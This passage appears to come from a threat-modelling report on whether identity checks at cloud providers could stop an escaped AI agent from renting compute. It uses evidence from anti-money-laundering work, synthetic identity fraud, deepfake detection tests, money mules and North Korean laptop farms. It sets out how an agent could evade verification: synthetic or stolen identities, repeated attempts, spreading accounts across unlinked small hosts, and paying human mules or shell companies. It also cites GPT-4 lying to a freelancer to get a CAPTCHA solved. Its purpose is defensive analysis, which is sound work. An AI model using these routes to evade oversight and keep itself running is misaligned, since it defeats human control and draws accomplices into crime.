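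Enforcement seems to change which banks and channels money passes through, and it helps the authorities find more cases. Ağca and colleagues looked for a fall in the underlying crimes, as did Lee and colleagues, but neither group found one. For an agent, the equivalent would be changing providers, which would hinder it but not stop it from running.

### How much money the authorities take back

Critics of AML rules often point to how small a share of criminal money governments recover. That share is the amount seized divided by an estimate of all the money criminals make or launder.

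The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime published the best-known estimate in 2011. It estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output, and that authorities had seized or frozen probably around 0.2% of such money, which would be about $3.2 billion. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that criminal proceeds in the EU were about €110 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. Authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of that, or €2.4 billion, but eventually confiscated only 1.1%, or €1.2 billion.

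Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, is even more pessimistic, estimating that AML policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that complying with it costs businesses and others more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol concedes that the data are poor and the methods inconsistent, and does not treat the numbers as definitive.

The amount of money that criminals launder is particularly uncertain, but a commonly quoted range is 2% to 5% of world output. The UN's figure of $3.2 billion recovered would be between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total, so the recovery rate would be low at either end of the range.

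A better objection is that recovery rates do not measure deterrence. Suppose criminals would launder $200 million if there were no controls. If controls deter half of that and the authorities seize $200,000 of the rest, the recovery rate is 0.2%. If controls deter none of it and the authorities seize $400,000, the rate is also 0.2%, even though criminals tried to launder twice as much. The rate also leaves out what criminals pay to get around the controls. If launderers charge 10%, their fees take a hundred times more from criminals than a 0.1% seizure rate does.

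In one respect, the numbers also overstate the effect of AML rules, because police often find criminal assets through informants or searches that have nothing to do with a bank's checks.

*Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?*, a 2018 article by the financial crime researchers Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, addresses the wider problem of evaluating anti-money-laundering (AML) controls. Reuter has since written a longer assessment. According to the University of Maryland's summary, *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, banks' controls now cost more, are more elaborate and intrude further on customers, yet nobody has shown that criminals launder less money than they did in 1989. Measurements of laundering are so poor that a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed, though a dramatic one probably would have been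 detected.

Checks at cloud providers would aim to stop agents from running, not to recover their money, so a low recovery rate for criminal money in banking has little bearing on whether verification would work for compute. The deterrent effect of identity checks matters more, but the banking data measure that worst.

### What investigators get from banks' reports

Even critics of the system generally accept that it produces useful records. Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the American regime expansive and expensive, but also pivotal to law enforcement. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies for a 2020 report. More than 70% had used banks' AML reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey did not measure how many cases would have failed without the reports.

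Banks also seem to file more suspicious activity reports where one would expect more crime. In the American data that Ağca and colleagues used, the drug-trafficking counties had 53% of bank branches in 2012 but produced 74% of the reports, about two and a half times as many per branch as elsewhere. Branches there also tend to serve richer and more populous areas, and their managers may file defensively because they know regulators are watching, so not all of the difference reflects better detection. But random flagging would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

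In banking, monitoring therefore has a somewhat better record than the initial document check. It also draws on more evidence. When a customer applies, the bank sees only what the customer chooses to send, but after a few months it also has a payment history, which is harder to fake.

If compute providers filed suspicious activity reports as banks do, the reports could help investigators trace an agent's accounts, but they are not designed for speed. The authorities may take months to use them, and the agent could keep running all that time if the provider waited for an official response.

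### How compute providers differ from banks

Banks have much more to lose than compute providers if they accept the wrong customer. Banks need a licence to operate and government examiners inspect them, while most compute providers have neither licences nor examiners. Regulators can also impose fines on the scale of HSBC's, which came to 8.7% of the bank's pre-tax profit for the previous year.

In this respect, compute providers are more like the company-formation firms in *Global Shell Games*. Those firms are numerous and often small, sell online to foreign customers, and can deliver within hours. The researchers had to find them through web searches because no complete list exists, and a regulator looking for small compute hosts would have the same problem. The American firms asked for certified ID in response to well under 1% of the researchers' inquiries. If compute providers were legally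 required to verify customers but nobody inspected them, their ID checks might be similarly rare.

Enforcement could also change who sells compute. If it affected cloud providers the way it affected American banks, small hosts would lose customers to the large clouds. That would probably make it harder for agents to acquire compute, since the large clouds already check new customers and limit what they can rent. It would not help much if the customers moved to small hosts abroad instead.

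One difference favours compute: a launderer may need only a single transfer to go through, while an agent needs its account to stay open.

The same monitoring is much more effective against an agent that needs an account for 30 days than against a launderer who needs one for a day. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching a bad account on any given day, the launderer succeeds 95% of the time. The agent keeps its account for the full 30 days only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), and the account lasts 20 days on average.

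The 5% daily chance of detection is invented, and a different figure would change the result considerably. At 0.5%, the agent gets its 30 days about 86% of the time, and the chance might be even lower for a small copy that behaves like an ordinary developer. Detection also may not be independent from one day to the next, because software that doesn't flag an account in a month may not flag it in a year.

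Launderers and agents also differ less than they first appear to. Many launderers move money through the same accounts for months or years, so banks get repeated chances to notice them too. An agent, meanwhile, might need an account only until it has earned enough to open the next one.

Losing an account can also hurt an agent less than a launderer. If a bank freezes an account holding $50,000, the launderer may never recover the money. An agent that pays by the hour might lose a few dollars of prepaid credit and any work it had not saved elsewhere. It can download open model weights again for free, but it cannot run them until another provider accepts it as a customer.

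## How do false identities pass verification?

If a cloud provider checks identity, an agent that has lost its account needs an identity to open another. It could use a real person's details without their knowledge or invent a person. Criminals have used both methods against banks for decades, and the records give some idea of which checks stop such fraud.

### Stolen and invented people

The owner of a stolen identity will usually notice an unfamiliar charge or debt and complain, but a synthetic identity has no owner to do so. According to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), some synthetic identities are entirely fictitious, while others include real details, often a Social Security number, which American businesses use to identify people. The number typically belongs to a child, an elderly person or a homeless person, who rarely checks their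 credit record.

Synthetic identity fraud can damage a child's credit before they reach adulthood, according to the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). Victims may not find out for years, and by then the fraudster has finished with the identity.

Whether an identity is stolen or invented matters less for buying compute than for bank fraud. Victims notice bank fraud because it costs them money. If an agent opened a cloud account in a stranger's name and paid the bills from its own earnings, the stranger would see no charge and might never learn of the account.

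### Why a consistent invention passes

*Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects suspicious activity reports, separates two steps. The first, validation, checks whether the identity exists, whether only one person claims it and whether the documents are genuine. The second, verification in the narrow sense, checks whether the identity belongs to the applicant. A stolen identity passes validation because it is real, but it should fail the second step because the applicant's face doesn't match. A synthetic identity should fail validation. If it passes, the second step adds little, because there is no real owner to compare the applicant with.

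Validation often relies on credit files, which are weaker evidence than they seem. When someone without a credit file applies for a loan, the lender asks a credit bureau, a company that records people's borrowing, about them. The bureau then opens a file on the applicant even if the lender turns them down. The next business to consult that file is partly comparing the applicant's claims with claims the same applicant made earlier, so a match is unsurprising. Honest customers may well match less closely, because they move house, change their names and make typing errors.

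Banks also lost a useful check in 2011, when the US government began assigning Social Security numbers at random. Before then, part of each number showed where it was issued, and a bank could notice if that didn't fit the applicant's story. The Federal Reserve thinks synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere because American businesses rely heavily on fixed personal details. The American figures may therefore overstate the problem for a provider in a country with a good national identity system.

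The most widely quoted failure rate comes from ID Analytics, a company that sold fraud detection. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) reports the company's finding that models built to catch ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of potential synthetic applicants. ID Analytics decided who counted as a potential synthetic applicant, so the figure leaves out any it missed and includes any real people it wrongly suspected. The older models probably did badly because an identity thief has to spend quickly before the victim notices, while a synthetic customer can take months or years to build a good record.

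Monitoring has trouble with such customers too. The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders had written off less than 30% of accounts that probably belonged to synthetic identities. The rest were still behaving like ordinary customers. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank often discovers that an identity is synthetic only after the customer stops paying and debt collectors cannot find a real person. A cloud provider would not get that warning from an agent that paid its bills.

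### Estimates from $182 million to $40 billion

Most figures for synthetic identity fraud come from companies that sell protection against it, though official bodies often quote them. The Federal Reserve took its estimate from Auriemma, a consulting firm, and the Boston Fed took a much larger one from FiVerity, which runs an anti-fraud platform. CFO Dive and Mitek's *What is synthetic identity fraud* give figures from the research firm Datos Insights. Mitek sells identity checks and published the newer research with Datos. TransUnion, whose estimate appears in Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025), sells fraud-detection tools as well as credit reports.

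| Source of the figure | Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auriemma | 2016 | $6 billion | Losses of US lenders |
| Banks' reports to FinCEN | 2021 | $182 million | Suspicious activity labelled as synthetic identity |
| FiVerity | 2023 | Over $35 billion | Losses from synthetic identity fraud |
| TransUnion | 2024 | Over $3.3 billion | US lenders' exposure |
| Datos Insights | 2025 | $2.94 billion | US losses on unsecured credit |
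| Datos Insights and Mitek | 2026 (projected) | Over $3.1 billion | US losses on unsecured credit |

The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* gives TransUnion's figure of $3.3 billion alongside industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. The gap is partly due to different definitions. TransUnion measured exposure, the money lenders stood to lose, and only for the types of credit it tracks. Datos counted losses, but only on lending without collateral, such as credit cards and personal loans. The Boston Fed doesn't explain how FiVerity calculated its figure. Companies that sell fraud detection benefit when lenders worry, so the largest totals are the most suspect.

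FinCEN has no commercial interest in its figures, but they cover only what banks notice and report. Of the 3.8 million reports it received in 2021, about 1.6 million concerned identity in some way and described $212 billion in suspicious activity. That total includes attempted payments and may count some money twice. About 423,000 reports involved false records, such as forged documents, about 222,000 involved identity theft, and only about 3,000 involved synthetic identities. Identity-related reports rose by more than 15% the following year, according to Kirby's *Prepared Remarks*, a speech by FinCEN's acting deputy director.

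The figure of 3,000 is almost certainly too low. Auriemma put the average loss at $15,000 per case, so its $6 billion total implies about 400,000 cases in 2016. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, banks would have labelled fewer than one case in ten correctly. They may have reported many of the others as false records. They also tend to book the losses as ordinary bad debt, because a borrower who never existed looks much like one who can't pay.

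These amounts depend on how much synthetic customers borrow, but a compute provider needs to know how often they get an account. An agent that pays in advance doesn't need the long credit history that a large loan requires. If it had to pass only the identity check, it might succeed more often than the lending losses suggest.

### Forged documents and faces

Generative AI can now imitate both the identity document and the live face usually required for remote checks. FinCEN (2024) warned that since 2023 banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI). Criminals had opened accounts with identity documents that banks suspected were AI-generated, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

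FinCEN gave no success rate, and its evidence can only come from fakes that somebody eventually noticed. Banks often found them by rechecking the documents used to open the account, and suspicious account activity prompted some of these checks. In some cases an image search can match the customer's photo to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks, but warns that criminals may be able to generate responses to those too.

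The FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes criminals in one country who combined details from stolen identity documents with their own details, and used these hybrid identities to get past banks' customer checks and facial recognition. A hybrid is harder to classify as stolen or synthetic, and a check designed for only one of these types may miss it.

#### How well detection works

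The best independent evidence on error rates comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* covers seven systems that check documents. The testers used identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes that a Homeland Security laboratory helped supply. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met the minimum on both measures.

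The department also tested liveness checks, which are supposed to tell a live person from a photo, mask or recording. An active check asks the applicant to do something, while a passive one analyses the image without asking. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of six active systems met at least the minimum standard for stopping fakes, but only one of 12 passive systems did. The published error rates include these:

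| Check | System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents or people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | No. 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Document | No. 5 (Incode) | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Passive liveness | No. 9 (Paravision) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active liveness | No. 5 (Idemia) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Active liveness | No. 2 | 0% | About 6% |

Document system 4 rejected nearly every genuine document and still accepted more than a tenth of the fakes, so strictness alone doesn't make a check secure. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies system 5 as Incode's. That system rejected very few genuine documents but accepted about one in seven fakes.

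Systems did better at comparing a selfie with the photo on a document. The department tested 16 of them with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the minimum standards. But a match shows only that the applicant looks like the photo, so it is no evidence of identity if the document was forged with a face the applicant chose.

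Combining checks makes fakes much less likely to pass. If a provider used Incode's document check and Idemia's liveness check, and their errors were independent, it would accept about 0.5% of fakes (0.138 × 0.033) and reject about 5% of honest applicants. An agent that made 50 independent attempts would almost certainly get through at least once if the provider used only the document check. With both checks, its chance would be about 20%, rising to about 90% if it made 500 attempts.

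The independence assumption favors the provider, since someone who can produce a good false document may also be good at producing a false face. The liveness results cover what a person presents to a camera, but not fake video fed directly into the check. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) lists this as a separate type of attack, and it seems more relevant to an autonomous agent, which has no body. Generative AI has improved since the tests, though detectors may have too.

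The document problem seems to have existed in an earlier round of the programme too. The department called the error rates there "quite large" and withheld the figures to avoid helping fraudsters, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

### What stronger evidence adds

A better check would use evidence that the applicant could not have created. Checking a government database comes closer to this than checking a credit file, because applying for a loan does not add anyone to the government's records. FinCEN found that banks had more trouble spotting impersonation without an authoritative source of this kind.

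Since 2008, the US Social Security Administration has offered a service that confirms whether a name, birth date and Social Security number belong together. At first it required the number holder's written consent and usually took several days, too slow for a business that opens accounts in minutes. The agency began piloting an electronic version in 2020, but Congress designed it for financial institutions and firms working for them, so a cloud provider could not simply sign up. The check should expose an invented person with a child's number, but not an applicant who has stolen a complete set of matching details. Such a set cost about $30 in 2019, according to Experian figures quoted by the Federal Reserve.

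Modern passports have a chip that makes them hard to forge. It holds the owner's details and photo, with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, which a forger cannot produce without that country's secret key. This is far stronger than judging a photo of the passport, a task that document systems did badly in the Homeland Security tests. The provider still has to confirm that the applicant is the passport's owner, so it also needs a reliable liveness check and face match. Another limitation is that many honest customers have no passport.

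With a national digital identity, a government or an approved company checks a person once and gives them a credential they can use elsewhere. Estonia has issued such credentials for more than two decades, and European Union countries were due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. American regulators have confirmed that banks can accept qualifying government-issued digital credentials, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF tightens risk based evaluations, delists four countries*. These credentials make it very hard to invent a person if the original check was sound. An agent could still use a real person's credential if it gained control of their phone or if the person handed the credential over.

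Appearing in person is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet, because it would need a human accomplice, who could be caught on camera or later identify whoever hired them. But in-person checks don't stop all human fraudsters. ID Analytics estimated that only about half of applicants with synthetic identities applied for credit through digital channels, and some fraudsters go to a branch because a visible person seems more believable. Requiring a visit would also be a drastic change for cloud providers, which have few places for customers to visit and sell to people on other continents.

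Each of these checks works best against a different kind of false identity. Checking a database exposes invented people, reading a document's chip exposes forgeries, and a live face match makes it harder to use someone else's genuine documents. A provider would have to combine the checks to stop all three. Even then, it would not know whether the verified person or an agent will operate the account afterwards.

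### When the applicant is software

Software applying under a false identity can keep the invented person's story consistent for months, answer every follow-up question and apply to many providers at once. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns that criminals can already use AI to apply to many institutions at once, and to adjust an account's behaviour when it triggers alerts. TransUnion, which sells fraud tools, claims that one person with a form-filling agent can now do the work of a ten-person fraud ring, but it offers this as an illustration and gives no measured case.

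There is some evidence that large numbers of applications are automated. SentiLink (2026), another seller of fraud detection, reported an "unprecedented bot attack" in a study of 236 million financial applications from the second half of 2025. Among TransUnion's clients, 8.3% of attempts to create an account in 2025 looked fraudulent, compared with 4.3% of logins. These suspicions are based largely on the devices people used, and the percentages don't show how many attempts came from software or succeeded. FATF lists laundering operations run entirely by AI agents as a potential risk.

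But many attempts also create more evidence. The Federal Reserve recommends looking for applications that share a device, internet address, street address or Social Security number. These links can reveal a suspicious group even when each application might look fine on its own. FATF describes a bank that asked a company with odd transactions for photos of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. An agent that reused images, wording or software settings across its applications could be caught in the same way.

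Links between accounts can also help a provider that detects one account find the others. Suppose an agent has 50 accounts at a provider, and each independently has a 2% chance of being detected in a given month. If nothing connects them, the agent loses one account a month on average. If finding any one of them leads the provider to all the others, the agent has a 64% chance of losing all 50 within the month (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The agent could reduce this risk by keeping the accounts separate, but each would then need its own identity, device and payment method, which would add to the cost of every copy.

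Invented people also tend to have short histories. As the Boston Fed notes, real people accumulate old email addresses, utility bills, fishing licences and fantasy football titles. An agent could build up a history for one invented person over time, but a population of agents that doubled every few weeks would need new identities much faster than they could age. It would have to steal old identities or use ones with little history. Providers could treat a short history as suspicious, but they would then wrongly flag more immigrants and people who have only recently gained access to credit.

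Linking applications in these ways requires someone to see them together. Banks can consult credit bureaus, but Equifax has still warned of fraudsters who use one respectable-looking identity to take out loans from several lenders on the same day. Compute providers have no equivalent of a credit bureau. If an agent spread 50 accounts across 50 small hosts, it might leave the same traces at each, but no host would have a second application to compare with the first.

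## Could people and companies open accounts for an agent?

Document and face checks look for forgeries, stolen details and invented people. A mule, meaning a real person who opens an account for an agent to control, can pass all of them. The passport is theirs, their face matches the photo, the government database confirms their details, and they can appear in person if the provider insists. They mislead the provider only about who will control the account. Better identity checks therefore do nothing against mules and may increase demand for them, because an agent that can no longer pass as an invented person has more reason to pay a real one.

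A provider could make applicants declare that the account is for their own use, but a mule can lie. It could also ask the account holder to appear again every few months. That might expose a stolen identity, but a mule who still gets paid can come back.

### How criminals recruit and use mules

Most evidence about mules comes from bank fraud. Recruiters find people who will receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on for a commission. Some know what they are doing, while others believe they have a job handling payments for a foreign firm. *Proceeds of fraud*, by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes networks of linked mule accounts that pass money between institutions or turn it into cash or cryptocurrency. More than half the money entering British mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to research by the think tank RUSI reported in Payments Industry Intelligence's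 *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*.

Since 2016, Europol has worked with banks and police forces on a recurring operation against mules. The European Banking Federation (2021), which takes part, published the results of one round, and gave later ones in *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*:

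| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Mules per recruiter | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 57 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 39 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 23 | 1,013 |

Recruiters may be more common than these ratios suggest, because investigators who trace stolen money find the mule's name first. The rounds also differed in length and in the countries involved, so the totals are weak evidence about whether muling is growing.

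The British trend is unclear too. Cifas runs a database in which banks and other firms record fraud. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* counts more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and a new filing category, and reports that 57% of the cases involved people under 30. A 69% rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, but Cifas recorded over 22,000 in the whole of that year, after introducing the category. If the counts are comparable, late 2025 had more cases than early 2026. The FCA's figure for 2022 is higher, at more than 39,000 accounts linked to mules.

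### Are mules hard to find?

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that online thieves run short of mules long before they run short of stolen passwords. They started from the rule that American banks must refund consumers for unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who could easily make an irreversible, untraceable transfer could send money to a secret account and then claim a refund. Banks therefore have to make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

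A thief can get around this by using a mule. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 by an irreversible method. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 in debt and so bears the loss instead of the victim.

Most mules therefore handle only one transfer, and thieves constantly need new ones. Passwords are much easier to get. Researchers who watched a single network of infected computers saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Prices also suggest that mules are scarcer than passwords. Sellers offered stolen passwords for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, leaving the rest for whoever could get it out. Florêncio and Herley had called mule recruitment the bottleneck a year earlier, in *Phishing and Money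 Mules*.

The evidence is old and indirect. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that asking prices on criminal forums don't prove that anyone bought anything, and that banks' fraud detection could also be the bottleneck. They limit their claims to American consumers' bank accounts.

This scarcity probably wouldn't apply to compute in the same way. Mules in bank fraud can't be used for long because victims complain. If an agent paid for its servers with money it had earned, there would be no victim and no transfer to reverse. The mule wouldn't end up in debt either, unless the agent left a bill unpaid, so the same person could keep lending their name and might recommend the work to friends. If providers didn't share information, one mule could also open accounts at dozens of them.

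The number of mules an agent needed would depend mainly on how long its accounts lasted. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent ran ten to an account, with a different mule for each account. If accounts lasted 30 days, the copies would need about 1,200 new mules a year. If accounts lasted one day, they would need 36,500, more than three times the number that police in 26 countries identified in Europol's 2023 operation. Mules could become scarce for agents too, but only if providers closed accounts quickly and kept the same people from opening new ones.

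### North Korea's hidden remote workers

The closest precedent for an agent working behind a hired person is a North Korean scheme that has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, which lets the country earn money despite sanctions. The workers are often in China or Russia. Americans help them by lending identities or by running "laptop farms", homes where they keep the employers' laptops switched on so the workers can control them from abroad.

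Three of these Americans lent their own names. According to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the workers used those names to get jobs and open bank accounts, and passed checks that included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. When the men pleaded guilty, the Justice Department reported that two of them had taken drug tests for the workers. Few cloud providers would require checks this strict, and the drug tests could not have revealed that someone else would do the job, because the person named on the application provided the samples.

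Other schemes mainly used stolen identities, with Americans supplying addresses and handling equipment. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the largest of those discussed here, Christina Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers the case of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who worked with four other Americans. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers the separate cases of Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot.

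| Accomplices | Period | US firms | Money the scheme earned | Paid to accomplices | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Sept 2019 – Nov 2022 | – | $1.28 million | $59,347 | 12 months (Travis) |
| Prince | June 2020 – Aug 2024 | Over 64 | $943,069 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Chapman | 2020 – Oct 2023 | 309 | $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| The Wangs and four others | 2021 – Oct 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 108 and 92 months (the Wangs) |
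| Knoot | July 2022 – Aug 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, according to Fortune (2025). The accomplices in the table received between 1% and 14% of the money, although the workers in Prince's case had other helpers whose pay is not included.

Four of the five schemes lasted three years or more, but individual identities may not have lasted nearly as long. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) notes that the workers change bank accounts, addresses and other identifiers unusually often because companies keep banning them. Prosecutors can also describe only the schemes that somebody found.

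The pay of the three men who lent their names gives a rough price for a mule. If each took part for the whole period, they earned about $3, $4 and $44 a day. The two lower rates would add a quarter to a third to the cost of a small copy, which is $12 a day. The highest would raise that cost to nearly five times as much, but would add only about 4% to the cost of a large copy, which is $1,016 a day. A mule for a cloud account would probably cost less, since they would not have to host a laptop or take a drug test, and several copies could share the account.

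An agent might be able to use a broker instead of finding each mule itself. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, sold and rented out accounts in other people's names. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, the FBI agent David Booth reported that Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and helped to run at least three American laptop farms with about 79 computers. One host in Virginia received 16 payments in 2023, mostly of $100. Photos in Didenko's email suggested that some people had knowingly lent their identities. Didenko later pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

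#### How investigators found the laptop farms

Chapman's scheme began to fail when one employer noticed discrepancies in an employee's addresses and saw that the employee's LinkedIn profile was superficial. In AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, the FBI agent Joe Hooper says the company's complaint led investigators to shipping records, which showed many computers going to one address. Investigators searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops.

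A cloud provider ships nothing to its customers, so a mule's account would not leave this clue. The closest equivalent would be a payment card, phone or internet address shared by many accounts.

The North Koreans have also adapted. According to the FBI, they now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that losing one does less damage. The most recent raids fit this description. The Justice Department (2026) announced in October that it had charged 14 people and seized about 187 devices after searches of more than 40 homes in Texas. That is fewer than five devices per home, even if all the devices came from those homes.

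The indictment alleges that two Americans and ten people in China used stolen or invented identities to hold jobs at more than 70 companies and collected about $3 million. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) dates the activity from 2019 to 2025, while *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) says it continued into 2026. American authorities had already raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 2025. CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted them, expected the latest action to have a limited, mostly local effect, but thought each disruption raised North Korea's costs.

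#### How far the comparison holds

An escaped agent would have to recruit, pay and supervise accomplices without the state backing that North Korea's teams have. The FBI describes dozens of these organised teams and considers North Korea the only country to have put national resources into this kind of employment fraud. But much of the work of managing accomplices is writing messages and sending payments, which an agent can do, and North Korea already hires freelancers in South Asia and West Africa for much of the rest of the scheme, including interviews and sometimes the job itself.

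Some of the workers kept their jobs for years, even though employers talk to their staff and read their work. A cloud provider may never speak to a small customer, so it could have less chance of noticing a mule. The FBI warns that no single sign identifies the workers, because their behaviour overlaps so much with ordinary remote work, and that aggressive controls could harm legitimate employees. A provider looking for mules would have the same difficulty, since plenty of honest customers let software or a contractor run their servers.

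### Companies with nobody behind them

A company can make an agent's account look more natural, especially if the agent rents a lot of compute. The Wangs set up at least three shell companies with no employees or operations, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars from American employers. *Global Shell Games* showed that many firms that sell shell companies ask for little or no identification.

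American law now requires less disclosure of who owns a company. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies would have had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there with a duty to report. Cloud providers had no right to search the register, so the change mainly affects investigators trying to find out who owns a company that someone has reported.

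A company might not need a human owner. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it without members. In many states, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern thought the agreement could override this rule. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the arrangement.

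The dispute matters less for customer verification, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company as well as its main owners. A company with no people would therefore have trouble opening an account, and a compute provider could apply the same rule. An agent would attract less attention by using a company with a mule as its owner, and this wouldn't depend on a new legal theory.

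Checking beneficial owners would still help against that. One mule might own ten companies, and a provider that checked only company names would treat them as ten customers. If it traced all ten to the same person, it could apply a single limit to them.

### Agents that hire people

Software can already hire people for small tasks. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a freelancer it had poor eyesight and persuaded them to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Researchers helped it carry out the steps, so the test showed its ability to persuade more than its ability to manage staff.

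RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid errands for people to do. It attracted much publicity and many sign-ups, but signing up is free, and early press reports found far fewer paid tasks than people looking for them. Some of the tasks were promotions for AI companies. None of this is good evidence that agents are recruiting people on their own initiative, let alone as mules.

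Ordinary job sites may matter more. The FBI says North Korean workers use well-known job boards to recruit people to attend an interview or keep a laptop at home, and look for Americans under financial stress who will do as asked without question. An agent could post similar ads without telling applicants that it is software.

### Someone to deter, question and charge

Unlike an escaped agent, a human accomplice can go to prison, and the financial penalties can far exceed the pay. Phagnasay earned at least $3,450 from lending an identity, and the court ordered him to forfeit $681,926. The three men's forfeitures total about $1.28 million, roughly everything the scheme earned in salaries, although most of that money had gone overseas.

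Penalties like these will deter some people, but only those who know about them and realise what they are being asked to do. Chapman thought at first she had found a job representing a foreign company. She later wrote that she could go to federal prison, AARP reports, but she carried on. She had joined the scheme because of money troubles. The FBI warns that the workers now also threaten Americans who want to stop.

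Accomplices can also lead investigators to others. The search of Didenko's email turned up the list of 871 identities, and the Wang investigation led to the seizure of 29 financial accounts. An agent's mule could likewise hand over messages, payment records and the names of other providers. Unlike an invented person, an unwitting mule may also come forward.

The people directing these schemes are much harder to catch. When the Wangs were sentenced in April 2026, eight other defendants were still at large. A criminal case against a mule would also move too slowly to stop an agent. The FBI searched Knoot's home in August 2023, but he was not sentenced until May 2026. The search ended Knoot's part in the scheme immediately because the laptops were in his house. But an agent's copies would be in a data centre, where they could keep running after the mule's arrest until the provider closed the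 account.

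## What happened when other online services verified their customers?

Companies that sell domain names, phone numbers and online accounts are more like small cloud hosts than banks or employers are. They sign up strangers within minutes, often for a few dollars or less, and the customer can easily go to a competitor, whereas banks and employers usually take days to assess an applicant and expect a long relationship. Several of these online services have tightened their identity checks, and in some cases researchers counted the abuse before and after.

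### Domain names in China

Spammers need a constant supply of domain names (website addresses such as example.com) because email filters soon block each one. For much of 2007 and 2008, CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn ending, offered names for one yuan (10 to 15 US cents) and asked for few documents, so spammers bought them in bulk.

On 14 December 2009 CNNIC began requiring paper documents and validation. It also limited registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars (the companies that sell domain names). At about the same time, the lowest price rose to 69 yuan (about $10). In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues looked up the registration dates of 1,000 domain names advertised in spam and tracked which domain endings appeared in spam emails and on a public blacklist.

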